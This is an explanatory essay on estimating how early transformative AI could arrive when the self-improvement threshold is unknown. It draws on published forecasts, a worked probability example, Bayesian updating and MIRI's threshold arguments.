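# How Early Could Transformative AI Arrive? Estimates When the Self-Improvement Threshold Is Unknown

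## What an early estimate is and why people want one

Transformative AI is artificial intelligence with an effect on society comparable to that of the agricultural or industrial revolution. People who forecast its arrival usually give one year, which is usually a median, the date by which they think arrival is as likely as not. An early estimate is the date by which arrival has a stated low probability, usually 10%. It is for people who want to know how soon transformative AI could arrive, rather than when it probably will.

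The two dates can lie years apart even for a single forecaster. Commenting on *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, a forecast that the AI Futures Project published in April 2026, the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt put his median for the full automation of AI research and development at about early 2031. His 25th percentile, the date by which he thought there was a one-in-four chance of it happening, was about mid-2028. His 10% date would be earlier still, but we can't tell how much earlier from these two figures alone. After a closer look, Greenblatt moved towards slightly later dates and remarked that his views were not very stable on reflection. Early estimates are often one careful person's judgement and can change within weeks.

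### Which event the date refers to

Definitions of transformative AI differ in ways that affect estimates of when it will arrive. Convergence Analysis' *Pathways to short TAI timelines* uses the comparison with the agricultural and industrial revolutions, but applies it to systems *capable* of transforming society to that extent. A system could meet that definition in a laboratory years before wages or output changed. *Forecasting Transformative AI* (Gruetzemacher, Paradice and Lee, 2019) instead defines it as AI that significantly transforms society by replacing humans in at least half of economically useful work. The paper adds that researchers had not agreed on how much transformation should count.

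Many forecasters now date something narrower. *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026), the forecast Greenblatt was commenting on, defines an Automated Coder as the point at which a leading AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for software. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) describes two later milestones. The first is a Superhuman AI Researcher, when a company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on the best human researchers working without AI. The second is Top-Expert-Dominating AI, which is better than top human experts at virtually all tasks and could automate all white-collar work. Visible economic change is a further event, and in *Quickly, There's No Time*, the writer Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) lists several more that people have in mind when they say "timelines", from the first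 physical effects, through the moment when human decisions can no longer change the outcome, to human extinction.

Forecasters disagree with one another, so comparing their dates does not show how much the choice of milestone matters. The Forecasting Research Institute, which surveys experts, reported in *Experts and superforecasters update their AI timelines* a median of 2050 for AI that outperforms a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation. Lifland and colleagues gave a 35–65% chance that AI able to do all white-collar work would arrive before 2028. These milestones are fairly similar, so most of the two-decade gap comes from disagreement between the forecasters.

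Gruetzemacher and colleagues asked the same people about five milestones. They surveyed attendees of three AI conferences in the summer of 2018, and 164 completed the questionnaire. Each milestone was defined by the share of the tasks humans are paid to do that AI could feasibly do at least as well as a typical human. Respondents answered with a number of years, and the table converts the median answers into calendar dates.

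| What AI could feasibly do | 10% chance by | 50% chance by |
|---|---|---|
| 50% of paid tasks, using many specialised systems | 2023 | 2028 |
| 90% of paid tasks, using many specialised systems | 2028 | 2043 |
| 90% of paid tasks, using one broadly capable system | 2033 | about 2051 |
| 99% of paid tasks, using many specialised systems | 2043 | 2068 |
| 99% of paid tasks, using one broadly capable system | 2048 | 2068 |

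These forecasts are out of date, but they show that the same people, on the same day, gave a 10% date 25 years later as the milestone became harder. The last two rows have the same median but early dates five years apart, so the median alone doesn't determine the early date. The wording of a question can matter as much as its substance. Gruetzemacher and colleagues describe a 2016 survey in which researchers gave a median of 45 years for "high-level machine intelligence" and 120 years for AI outperforming humans at all jobs, although the survey's designers intended the two questions to be logically equivalent.

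### AI that improves AI

Much of the case for very early dates goes back to an argument that the British statistician I. J. Good published in 1965. Good imagined an "ultraintelligent machine" that far surpasses any human at every intellectual activity. Since designing machines is an intellectual activity, such a machine could design a better machine than any human could, and that machine could design one better still. Good concluded that an "intelligence explosion" would follow. Researchers now call this process recursive self-improvement, in which each AI system helps build a more capable one that then does the next round of work.

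Good's version required a machine that beat humans at everything, but the modern version needs only one that is good at AI research. *Are we close to an intelligence explosion?* (Hastings-Woodhouse, 2025) imagines a company building a model that outperforms its own top engineers at improving AI. Training a model takes roughly 100 to 1,000 times as much computing power as running it, so the company could run a great many copies at once, day and night. Neither version gives a date, and both leave open how good the first machine must be and whether each improvement makes the next one easier or harder to find.

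Three situations are easy to confuse in discussions of this argument, and a forecast for one is a poor guide to the others. In the first, AI helps human researchers get more done, but they still choose the problems and judge the results. In the second, AI does the research alone. In the third, improvement sustains itself, with each gain in capability producing enough further research to bring the next gain sooner, without extra people or faster growth in the supply of chips.

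Full automation does not guarantee self-sustaining acceleration. In *Updates from METR report*, Davidson (2026) describes a loop in which more capable AI supplies more research labour, which increases total research effort, which in turn produces more capable AI. Progress keeps accelerating only if the loop as a whole is strong enough, and a shortage of computing power for experiments could weaken it even with unlimited AI researchers. If the loop is too weak, Davidson expects that automating AI research would still make progress two or three times faster, but that it would not continue to accelerate. He wrote in November 2026 that new evidence had strongly shortened his expected wait for full automation but only moderately raised his belief in self-sustaining acceleration.

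The self-improvement threshold is the level of AI capability above which AI's own contribution to AI research keeps progress accelerating without faster growth in human effort or hardware. Nobody knows how far above present capability the threshold lies or how fast capability would grow beyond it, and an early estimate that relies on the threshold has to deal with both unknowns.

Two of Convergence Analysis' scenarios show how the unknowns combine. In one, growth in computing power stalls and automated AI research is only strong enough to keep progress at its current rate, but transformative AI still arrives by 2035 because it was already near. In the other, automation speeds up progress so much that it hardly matters how much further AI had to advance. If the self-improvement threshold is near but growth after it is slow and much progress is still needed, transformative AI may not arrive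 early. Crossing the threshold may also be unnecessary, since larger training runs are enough by themselves in one of the group's scenarios.

Even a single forecaster can be very uncertain about the speed. In the AI Futures Project's *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, from August 2026, Brendan Halstead adjusted his simulations of the time between the Automated Coder and AI that is better than top experts. For each run, he randomly chose a cap of two years, five years, ten years or no limit. In a quarter of the runs, he also set a minimum of six months to allow for delays the model left out.

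There may be no sharp self-improvement threshold, because AI research consists of many tasks and AI masters some of them long before others. The AI Futures Project therefore models the automated share of coding work as an S-shaped curve, which rises slowly, then steeply, then slowly again. Davidson thinks that a shortage of computing power for experiments has not yet prevented a large speed-up but could still become a constraint later, so progress might sustain itself over one range of capability but not the next. Mowshowitz grants that recursive self-improvement does not begin at an exact moment, but still finds it useful to speak of a point where it has clearly begun in earnest. Hastings-Woodhouse warns that a company could cross the threshold without noticing.

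A gradual threshold would give people time to step in, which is sometimes taken as a reason for calm, but it could still come early. In early 2025, by Hastings-Woodhouse's account, the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano thought runaway improvement was possible but a slow ramp more likely. AI companies may already be at the low end of such a ramp. A ramp also has no natural event that forecasters could put a date on, which is one reason they use markers such as the Superhuman AI Researcher.

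### Possible, probable and expected

Someone who says "It could happen by 2027" may mean only that such an early date is possible, that it has a specific probability, such as 10%, or that they expect it to happen in 2027. Each claim needs more evidence than the one before, but people often switch between them in public debate.

Convergence Analysis argues that transformative AI could arrive by 2035. It describes seven routes that it calls plausible, but it gives no probability for that date. The group says that having several routes should strengthen belief in an early arrival. That is reasonable, but the size of the effect depends on the probability of each route, which the group does not give. Seven mutually exclusive routes would add up to 7% if each had a 1% chance, and to 70% if each had a 10% chance.

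Many people read the title of *AI 2027*, a month-by-month story of an intelligence explosion, as a prediction. Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues (2025) later added a note to prevent misunderstanding, explaining that 2027 had been their most likely single year and that their medians were later. This is possible because a forecaster might give 2027 a 15% chance, more than any other year, but spread the remaining 85% so thinly over later decades that the median falls well after 2027. At the launch, in *Introducing AI 2027*, Scott Alexander had suggested that readers think of the story as an "80th percentile fast scenario". Taken literally, that means about a one in five chance of events moving at least that fast, which is close to an early estimate.

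By November 2026, some of the same people had moved from giving a probability to stating an expectation. A report by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, on how much AI was speeding up research at the AI company Anthropic had led Lifland and colleagues to think a Superhuman AI Researcher would likely arrive during 2027. Mowshowitz put the chance somewhat under 50% and worried that others were treating superintelligence in 2027 as the baseline rather than a possibility. *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (Mother Jones, 2026) quotes Christiano as saying there was a "reasonable chance" of a catastrophe within six months. This is a stronger claim than saying a catastrophe is possible, but it gives no number that could be scored later. The article also reports that most people who fear such outcomes thought they were a few years away, not a few months.

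### Who plans by the early date

People preparing for transformative AI have to finish before it arrives, and a plan timed to the median has an even chance of finishing too late. If a set of safeguards takes two years to build, someone working to Greenblatt's mid-2028 date had to begin in mid-2026. Someone working to his median could wait until early 2029, but by his figures there would be a more than one in four chance that AI had taken over AI research before the work began.

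How low a probability to plan for depends on how much worse it is to be ready too late than too early. A standard result in operations research is that if each year of being unprepared causes *k* times as much loss as each year of being ready too early, the readiness date that minimizes expected loss is the one by which arrival has a probability of 1/(1 + *k*). That date is the median if the two losses are equal, and the 10% date if the loss from being late is nine times as large. Nobody has measured *k* for transformative AI, so the usual 10% is a convention. People who think a late start could be irreversible have reason to consider even lower probabilities.

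AI companies face this problem in their own safety policies. Anthropic has set a threshold at the point where AI speeds up its research enough to fit two years of progress into one. Rodriguez writes in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* that by then the company plans to have made its models harder to steal and to be monitoring everything that happens inside its AI development. The deadline depends on an event, so the company cannot know the date in advance. In August 2026, Anthropic said it did not believe it had reached the threshold. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Mowshowitz quotes Ajeya Cotra of METR, who said after METR's investigation that it looked as if the company had already crossed it. METR's estimate is rough, and Anthropic kept much of the evidence out of the public version.

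Lifland and colleagues interpreted METR's findings as a 1.7-fold acceleration due to AI. Forecasters had given little warning of a speed-up that large. Three months earlier, even the group's most aggressive model-based forecast had given it less than a 4% chance of happening by November.

The early date limits which policies governments have reason to start. Convergence Analysis argues that the arrival date determines which safeguards are feasible before society changes, and laws take years to draft and enforce. Planners also need to allow for a later arrival. Mowshowitz objects both to plans that assume more time than 2027 allows and to plans that stake everything on 2027 with no fallback if events take longer.

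Governments also have to check what a forecast assumes about their own behaviour. Since August 2026, the AI Futures Project's dates have assumed that AI development goes as fast as is technically feasible, with no deliberate slowdown. A government deciding whether to intervene should therefore read them as the dates to expect if governments do not intervene.

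## Calculating an early date from two unknowns

A forecaster can divide the wait for transformative AI at the self-improvement threshold:

arrival time = time to the threshold + time from the threshold to the target

The target is the level of AI the forecast is about. The time to reach the threshold depends on how far away it is and how fast AI is improving now. The time from the threshold to the target depends on how much further the target is and how fast AI improves after the threshold. Researchers can try to measure how fast AI is improving now, but they have to guess the rest.

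Some published forecasts have this structure, although they divide the wait at a different point. The AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) simulates when an AI company could automate all its coding and how long reaching superintelligence would then take, where superintelligence means AI much better than the best humans at virtually all cognitive tasks. In Astral Codex Ten's *My AI Opinions*, Scott Alexander also estimates the gap between human-level and superhuman AI separately, but without a simulation. The two-part sum leaves out cases where AI reaches the target without crossing the threshold, so a forecaster who thinks those likely has to allow for them separately.

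### Why the two 10% dates don't add up

Adding the 10% figures for the wait until the threshold and the wait after it usually gives a date that is too early to be the 10% date for the two combined. If the two waits are independent, there is only a 1% chance that both are that short. The total can also be that short if one wait is longer and the other is shorter, so the chance of a total no longer than the sum is above 1%, but usually well below 10%.

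The forecaster needs the joint distribution, which gives the probability of every combination of the two waits. In December 2025, Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project gave a 10% chance of automated coding by mid-2027 and a 30% chance that superintelligence would follow automated coding within a year. The chance of both is 3% if the two are independent, but 10% if superintelligence always follows within a year when automated coding arrives by mid-2027. Lifland's two figures fit either case, so we can't work out his early date for superintelligence from them.

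Combining medians has the same problem. The AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* (2026) explains that setting every input of the project's model to its median sometimes gives a significantly different date from the median simulated date. Forecasters therefore draw all the inputs at random many times and rank the resulting dates.

### A worked example

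The following numbers are invented. Suppose AI gains 2 units of capability a year. The threshold is equally likely to be any whole number of units from 1 to 10 ahead, so AI will take between six months and five years to reach it. The target is 6 units beyond the threshold. After the threshold, progress stays at 2 units a year, triples to 6 or rises tenfold to 20, each with a probability of one third. The last 6 units therefore take 3 years, 1 year or 0.3 years. For now, assume that the speed after the threshold is independent of the distance to it.

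Ten distances and three speeds make 30 equally likely combinations. The table gives the arrival time for each, in years from today.

| Distance to threshold | Time to threshold | Arrival if speed rises tenfold | Arrival if speed triples | Arrival if speed is unchanged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 unit | 0.5 | 0.8 | 1.5 | 3.5 |
| 2 units | 1.0 | 1.3 | 2.0 | 4.0 |
| 3 units | 1.5 | 1.8 | 2.5 | 4.5 |
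| 4 units | 2.0 | 2.3 | 3.0 | 5.0 |
| 5 units | 2.5 | 2.8 | 3.5 | 5.5 |
| 6 units | 3.0 | 3.3 | 4.0 | 6.0 |
| 7 units | 3.5 | 3.8 | 4.5 | 6.5 |
| 8 units | 4.0 | 4.3 | 5.0 | 7.0 |
| 9 units | 4.5 | 4.8 | 5.5 | 7.5 |
| 10 units | 5.0 | 5.3 | 6.0 | 8.0 |

Three combinations make up 10% of the probability, and fifteen make up 50%. The three earliest arrivals are 0.8, 1.3 and 1.5 years away, so the 10% date is 1.5 years away. The median is the fifteenth arrival, at 4.0 years, and the 90% date is the twenty-seventh, at 6.5 years.

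Adding the two 10% figures gives 0.5 + 0.3 = 0.8 years, but only one of the 30 combinations is that quick, so the real probability of arrival by then is about 3%. Adding the medians gives 2.5 + 1 = 3.5 years, by which time the probability is 40%, not 50%. Adding the 90% figures errs in the other direction, giving 7.5 years, a year later than the real 90% date. Averages do add (2.75 + 1.43 = 4.18 years), which may be why people expect percentiles to.

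In all three cases where transformative AI arrives within 1.5 years, the threshold is 1 or 2 units away. A threshold 4 units away takes two years to reach, so arrival takes at least that long however fast progress is afterwards. A near threshold isn't enough by itself, because without a speed-up arrival takes 3.5 years even with the nearest one.

In this example, the early date depends more on the threshold's position than on the speed. If we rule out the tenfold speed and give its probability to the threefold one, the 10% date moves from 1.5 to 2.0 years. If we keep the speeds and rule out the two nearest thresholds, it moves to 2.5 years. Someone arguing against an early date would therefore do best to start with the reasons for thinking the threshold is near.

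Real forecasts have a much longer tail. In *Broad Timelines*, an essay for the research group Forethought, the philosopher Toby Ord describes Daniel Kokotajlo's forecast for Top-Expert-Dominating AI. Its 10% date was about one year away and its median four, similar to the example, but its 90% date was more than 25 years away. The example has no such tail because its threshold is at most 10 units ahead.

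### What happens when a year passes

Suppose AI gains 2 units over the next year and nobody observes a crossing. We can then rule out the thresholds at 1 and 2 units. The remaining eight are now 1 to 8 units ahead, which leaves 24 combinations. The 10% date is the third earliest of these, still 1.5 years away. The median is the twelfth, now 3.5 years away. Measured from the original starting point, the 10% date is now a full year later and the median half a year later.

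| Quiet years so far | Chance of crossing in the next year | Wait until 10% date | Wait until median | 10% date, from the original start | Median, from the original start |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20% | 1.5 | 4.0 | 1.5 | 4.0 |
| 1 | 25% | 1.5 | 3.5 | 2.5 | 4.5 |
| 2 | 33% | 1.3 | 3.0 | 3.3 | 5.0 |
| 3 | 50% | 1.3 | 2.3 | 4.3 | 5.3 |
| 4 | 100% | 0.8 | 1.5 | 4.8 | 5.5 |

A year after warning that transformative AI could arrive in 18 months, the forecaster says 18 months again. The assumptions are the same, and the forecaster has only crossed off the possibilities that the quiet year ruled out, but the repeated estimate looks bad to an outsider.

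The last row also shows how artificial the example is, since we assumed that the threshold was certain to be within 10 units. *The Ups and Downs of the Hope Function In a Fruitless Search* (Falk, Lipson and Konold, 1994) works out what happens without that certainty. In its main problem, there is an 80% chance that a letter is in a desk with eight drawers, and it is equally likely to be in any of them. After four empty drawers, the chance that the letter is in the desk at all has fallen to 67%, but the chance that it is in the next drawer has risen from 10% to 17% because there are fewer drawers left.

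The same calculation works for the threshold. Suppose there is a 20% chance that the threshold isn't within 10 units. After four years without crossing it, the probability that it was within 10 units falls from 80% to 44%, while the probability of crossing it in the next year rises from 16% to 44%. A forecaster can therefore, without contradiction, become more doubtful that the threshold is within range and also think it more likely to be crossed next year.

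### How much a missed early date counts against a forecaster

A missed date counts very little against a forecast that gave it a low probability. Suppose you are undecided between a forecaster who gives a 10% chance of arrival by some date and a sceptic who gives no chance at all. If the date passes without an arrival, Bayes' rule lowers your trust in the forecaster from 50% to 47%. After ten misses in a row, each on a new date with a 10% chance, it is still 26%. By the forecaster's own figures, a run of seven misses is about as likely as not, and at 18 months each, that run would take more than ten years. In December 2025, Kokotajlo put the chance of "things going crazy" by the end of 2026 at about 9%, so a quiet end to 2026 would hardly count against him.

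This protects bad forecasters as well as good ones. Someone who announced "a 10% chance within 18 months" every year, without calculating anything, would have matched the first two rows of the table exactly. If a method's early date always moves later, forecasters need some way to test the method other than waiting for the date.

One test is to compare how far the dates moved with how far the method implies they should move. In the example, a quiet year should push the median back by half a year. If the median moves by three years, the forecaster has changed an assumption and should explain which one.

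A forecaster can also follow the probability for a fixed date. At the start, the chance of arrival within 4.0 years is 50%. If the threshold is crossed in the first year, which has a 20% chance, the probability of arrival by that date rises to 100%. If it isn't crossed, which has an 80% chance, the probability falls to 37.5%. The average of the two new figures, weighted by their chances, is still 50%. Small downward revisions are normal because the less likely upward revision is large, but a forecaster who expects on average to revise a probability downwards should lower it now.

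The most useful test is to check what the method implies about events before the threshold, such as the rate of progress or how much AI helps researchers. The model that Lifland and colleagues used failed this test in November 2026, when METR's findings implied a speed-up to which the model had given very little probability. Such a failure is much stronger evidence against a model than the passing of a date by which it gave a 10% chance of arrival. In this case, the model had predicted progress that was too slow. Lifland and colleagues then kept only the simulated histories that matched the new speed-up, which is the same operation as crossing off thresholds in the example. The median date for a Superhuman AI Researcher in those histories was February 2027. When they also required the histories to match a smaller speed-up in May 2026, the forecast became later again.

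Kokotajlo's forecasts have moved both earlier and later. According to the AI Futures Project, his median for artificial general intelligence, or AI that can do roughly everything people can, was about 2070 in 2018 and 2030 by November 2020. It reached 2027 at the end of 2022 and was still 2027 in January 2025, but within a year it had moved to the end of 2030. An uneventful year alone is unlikely to explain such a large change. The AI Futures Project attributed most of the change in its views on automated coding to corrections in its modelling rather than to new evidence. By April 2026 his dates were getting earlier again, and *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* moved his median for the Automated Coder from late 2029 to mid-2028.

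The public judges a missed date more harshly than Bayes' rule would justify. In a piece published by Forethought, Ord warned that most people feel entitled to complain once a named year arrives and the event hasn't happened. He expected forecasters to lose credibility this way in 2027, because so many newspapers had reported *AI 2027* as a firm prediction. A forecaster can limit this loss of credibility by publishing the 10% and 50% dates together and saying in advance how both will move if nothing happens.

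### Changing the assumptions

Someone who doesn't know whether the threshold is close or enormously far away may not want to treat 1 unit and 10 units as equally likely. In *Forecasting transformative AI: what's the burden of proof?*, Holden Karnofsky similarly suggests starting out somewhat agnostic about whether developing transformative AI takes a few decades or thousands of years. One way to represent this uncertainty is to spread the probability evenly on a log scale, so that each doubling of the distance gets the same share. In the example, we could make the threshold equally likely to lie 1, 2, 4, 8 or 16 units ahead.

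The assumption that distance and speed are unrelated is also questionable. In the AI Futures Project's simulations, a near threshold and fast growth tend to go together. Growth after automation was at least as explosive as in the group's earlier model in 17% of all simulations, but in 35% of those that reached superhuman coding in 2027. This is partly because an input that makes automation powerful before full automation also makes it powerful afterwards.

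Kokotajlo isn't sure about this. He points out that if the threshold takes a long time to reach, companies will have built vast amounts of computing power by then, and growth could be extremely fast once AI crosses it. That would link *distant* thresholds with fast growth.

To see the effect of each view, we can keep the three speeds equally likely overall but let their probabilities depend on the distance to the threshold. Under the first view, if the threshold is 1 to 5 units away, the tenfold speed has a probability of one half, the threefold speed one third and no speed-up one sixth. If it is 6 to 10 units away, the tenfold speed has a probability of one sixth, the threefold speed one third and no speed-up one half. Kokotajlo's alternative swaps the probabilities for the two distance ranges.

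| Assumption | 10% date | Median | 90% date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original example | 1.5 | 4.0 | 6.5 |
| Threshold at 1, 2, 4, 8 or 16 units | 1.3 | 4.0 | 9.0 |
| Threshold at 0.5, 1, 2, 4, 8 or 16 units | 0.8 | 3.3 | 9.0 |
| Near threshold makes high speed more likely | 1.3 | 4.0 | 7.0 |
| Near threshold makes high speed less likely | 2.0 | 4.3 | 6.0 |

The first log-scale version has the same median as the original, but its early date is a little earlier and its late date much later. Two forecasters could therefore agree on a median of four years without noticing that they disagree about the early and late dates. A weakness of the log scale is that somebody has to decide where it starts. In the next row, adding one more possible threshold, half a unit away, brings the 10% date forward from 1.3 to 0.8 years. Not knowing the threshold gives us no basis for deciding whether to include this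 extra value.

The log scale also changes how a quiet year affects the forecast. If the possible thresholds are 1, 2, 4, 8 or 16 units, one quiet year leaves the 10% date 1.3 years away and the median 4.0 years away, the same as before. After a second quiet year, both are further away, at 2.3 and 5.0 years. This happens because each quiet year rules out near thresholds and leaves ones that are much further off. A forecast that always puts the date about four years away may therefore be consistent, but it is especially hard to distinguish from a bad forecast.

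A quiet year can also widen the range. In the original example, the gap between the 10% and 90% dates shrinks from 5.0 to 4.5 years, but in the log-scale version it grows from 7.7 to 8.7. The AI Futures Project, answering a reader's question about its own model, expected another year of data to reduce the uncertainty on average. But it said the uncertainty could increase if arrival began to look later, because the probability would be spread over more years.

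Correlation affects the early date more than the median. When near thresholds and high speed tend to occur together, the median stays at 4.0 years and the 10% date moves to 1.3 years. In the most extreme case, a threshold 1 unit away always comes with the tenfold speed. Adding the two 10% figures then gives the correct 10% date, 0.8 years.

Real capability has no agreed unit, which is a harder problem. The AI Futures Project has used time horizons, the length of task, measured by how long it takes a skilled human, that an AI can complete at a given success rate. In *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, the project conceded that it is unclear which time horizon corresponds to an Automated Coder, or whether any finite one does. If none does, the threshold can't be placed on that scale, and the calculation can't start without a better one.

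### Choosing the percentile

The 1/(1 + *k*) rule for choosing a percentile follows from expected cost. Let a year of being ready too soon cost 1, so that a year of being late costs *k*, and write *F*(*d*) for the probability that transformative AI has arrived by date *d*. The expected cost of aiming to be ready at *d* is

expected years early + *k* × expected years late

Now consider putting off the readiness date by one day. With probability *F*(*d*), transformative AI has already arrived and the extra day of being late costs *k*. With probability 1 − *F*(*d*), it hasn't arrived and the planner saves a day of being ready too soon, worth 1. Waiting is worthwhile as long as the expected saving is larger than the expected loss:

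1 − *F*(*d*) > *k* × *F*(*d*), which is the same as *F*(*d*) < 1/(1 + *k*)

The best date is the one at which the two sides are equal, so *k* = 9 gives the 10% date.

In the original example, the expected loss is 4.2 for being ready immediately, 3.4 for aiming for 0.8 years, 3.0 for aiming for the 10% date at 1.5 years, and 6.8 for aiming for the median at 4.0 years. Aiming for the median is therefore worse than being ready immediately. The expected loss is flat between 1.5 and 1.8 years because none of the 30 arrivals falls in that interval.

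People disagree about *k*, but in the example a nearly fivefold increase, from *k* = 4 to *k* = 19, moves the best date by one year, from 2.3 years away to 1.3. Delaney, in *What timelines to act on*, suggests that people working on AI safety should perhaps focus on the 30th percentile, which is 3.0 years away in the example. He reaches that figure by weighing practical considerations, not from a value of *k*, but the rule would give the same percentile if being late were about 2.3 times as bad as being early.

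The best date can depend on how the harm from late safeguards builds up, as well as on its size. Under the rule, each further year of lateness does the same damage as the last, but some people think all the damage would occur at the moment transformative AI arrives without safeguards. If being late does as much harm as nine years of early preparation, no matter how late the safeguards are, the best date in the example moves from 1.5 to 1.3 years.

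### Haste, portfolios and tiny probabilities

Preparing in a hurry can waste money and do other harm. A campaign that stakes its reputation on transformative AI arriving by 2027 may be ignored in 2032. People who plan only for the next three years won't found research fields or train students, and Ord, in a piece published by Forethought, lists several more kinds of work that take years to produce results. He also warns that people who expect little time are more willing to compromise their values to please whoever is in power now.

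The rule can account for some of this. If the harm from haste triples the loss from each year of being too early, *k* falls from 9 to 3, the right percentile rises from 10% to 25%, and the date in the example moves from 1.5 to 2.8 years. But rushing the work also does harm that doesn't depend on how early it is finished. If safeguards take two years to build properly, a planner who starts today has a one in six chance in the example that transformative AI will arrive before the safeguards are ready. A crash programme could reduce that chance but produce worse safeguards. The planner can't use *k* to decide which is better, because the rule assumes the same safeguards whatever the date.

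Even so, Delaney partly defends planning for an early arrival. He argues that switching from that plan to one for a late arrival is easier than the reverse, since a late arrival leaves time to change course. He makes an exception for work such as building a community, which takes years and can't be hurried at the end.

Societies and most individuals don't need to pick one date. Kokotajlo's distribution, as Ord presents it, put 28% of the probability in the current US presidential term, 35% in the next, 13% in the one after and 24% later still. Planning only for the most likely term would ignore almost two thirds of the probability. Forethought's *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* (2026) recommends weighing the probability of each scenario by how much good the work would do in it. If a year's work would do twice as much good with AI arriving in the current term as in the next,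 the current term would get a weight of 56 (28 × 2) against 35, making it the higher priority. *timelines to what a proposal* objects to treating arrival as a deadline at all, because the decisions that matter most will probably fall both before and after the main milestones.

The cost rule is hard to apply when the loss is enormous. If being late could mean human extinction, one might set *k* at a million, and the planner should then be ready by the date at which the chance of arrival reaches one in a million. Hardly anyone could say when that is. The plan would depend entirely on the most speculative part of the forecast, and whoever could imagine the worst outcome would set everybody's schedule. Ord's median for transformative AI is 2038, but he told the interviewer Robert Wiblin that he couldn't rule out arrival within nine months. With a large enough *k*, he would have to be ready within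 those nine months, regardless of the rest of his forecast.

One reply is that *k* should count only the loss that preparation can prevent. If nothing we could finish in a month would help, then an arrival next month gives us no reason to hurry, however terrible it would be. A second reply is that the stakes are just as high if AI arrives late. Resources used on a plan for next month can't go to treaties or research that might prevent the same catastrophe in 2038, so preparing too soon also carries some risk of catastrophe. Because both sides of the ratio then include a risk of extinction, *k* could be quite modest. Ord likewise advises governments to hedge against early arrival while building institutions and technical methods that may need many years.

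## Arguments that the threshold could be close

In the worked example, transformative AI arrived early only when the self-improvement threshold was one or two units away. Some people argue that a real threshold could be that close because nobody knows where it is. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that wants governments to prevent companies from building superintelligence, makes this argument in *Why expect smarter-than-human AI to be developed any time soon?* Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of MIRI develop it in *Will AI cross critical thresholds and take off?*, part of the online supplement to their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*.

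### The argument from ignorance

Put as a list of premises, the argument runs as follows.

1. A small, gradual change in the parts of a system can make a large difference to what the whole system does.
2. Intelligence has at least one threshold of this kind, because chimpanzee and human brains are similar but humans have achieved vastly more. AI may have additional ones, since it could start to improve itself.
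3. Nobody knows what took our ancestors over their threshold, so nobody can look at a current AI system and tell how far it is from an equivalent one.
4. People who don't know the distance can't be confident that it is large.

Yudkowsky and Soares use "threshold" to mean any point where a small further increase produces a very different result. The self-improvement threshold is one of their examples.

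MIRI concludes that no observation or theory rules out superintelligence within the next year. The philosopher Nick Bostrom said in 2025 that we can't confidently exclude its arrival within a year or two. Similar arguments predate modern language models. *How Feasible Is the Rapid Development of Artificial Superintelligence?* (2016) found no meaningful lower limit on the time AI would need to become superhuman, and judged it plausible that AI systems could become dominant within days or weeks.

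MIRI concludes only that nothing rules out a close threshold. It grants that nothing rules out a distant one either, and that language models could stall while researchers struggle to find a better approach. To draw an early estimate from this, we need to know whether the analogies are evidence of where the threshold is.

### Chimpanzees and humans

Yudkowsky and Soares point out that humans have no special engineering module that explains why we can go to the moon and chimpanzees can't. Both species have a visual cortex, an amygdala and a hippocampus. Human brains are wired somewhat differently and have a more developed prefrontal cortex, but the main visible difference is that they are three or four times larger. They also grew gradually, so a series of small steps led to an enormous gap in ability.

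This is good evidence that similar brains can produce very different results, but brain size may not explain most of the gap. Human brains reached roughly their present size well over a hundred thousand years before anyone farmed, and a person who grew up with no access to other people's knowledge could neither farm nor build a rocket. Much of the gap opened because people could pass on what they had learned. Yudkowsky and Soares acknowledge that language and science may not act as thresholds for AI, which has had some knowledge of both from the start. If language was what mattered, today's models have already crossed that threshold, and the comparison gives no reason to expect another.

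Paul Christiano has long made a different objection. Evolution wasn't selecting chimpanzees for their ability to invent technology, so that ability could stay undeveloped for millions of years and then improve quickly once it became useful. AI companies work on useful abilities constantly, so we should expect those abilities to improve more steadily. A possible reply is that companies mostly improve what they can measure. Good judgement about which research to pursue is hard to measure, so it could lag and then catch up suddenly.

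The comparison between chimpanzees and humans is even weaker evidence of how far away the threshold is. Yudkowsky and Soares suggest that a model three or four times larger might be enough, but also that AI might need an entirely different architecture and a decade of scientific advances. They note that OpenAI's GPT-2 had about 1.5 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a model, and that an unofficial estimate for GPT-4, four years later, was 1.8 trillion. That 1,200-fold increase is equivalent to between five and six successive 3.5-fold increases. Progress over those years was impressive, but few people would say it included five leaps as large as the one from chimpanzees to humans.

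Yudkowsky and Soares also use human history to warn that most of the change could come at the end. Hominids took millions of years to get halfway to the moon, they write, and two days to complete the journey. But newspapers had reported for years that the Americans planned to go. The example shows how quickly the last stage of a process can pass, but we can't use it to estimate how much warning there would be beforehand.

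### Nuclear chain reactions

When a uranium atom splits, it releases neutrons that can split other atoms. The multiplication factor is the average number of neutrons that each neutron produces in the next generation. At a factor of 0.99, a population of neutrons almost disappears after 1,000 generations, while at 1.01 it grows about 21,000-fold. Adding a little uranium can move the factor smoothly from 0.99 to 1.01, so a gradual change can turn decline into explosive growth.

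Burtsev (2026) works out an equivalent factor for AI research in *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement*. This factor compares how much a gain in AI's research ability raises the productivity of later research with how much harder further progress becomes. If the first effect is larger, each gain leads to a bigger one in the next development cycle. Such a threshold can therefore exist without any sudden change in the technology.

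In Burtsev's model, though, the strength of the feedback depends on both the AI's capability and how well a company tests AI-generated ideas and builds them into its next system. The same AI could therefore be above the threshold at one company and below it at another. Companies can also cross the threshold together. Suppose that, after allowing for the growing difficulty of research, each unit of improvement at either of two companies leads to 0.7 further units there and 0.4 units at the other. Neither company could sustain the process alone, but together they could, because each unit leads to 1.1 units across the two.

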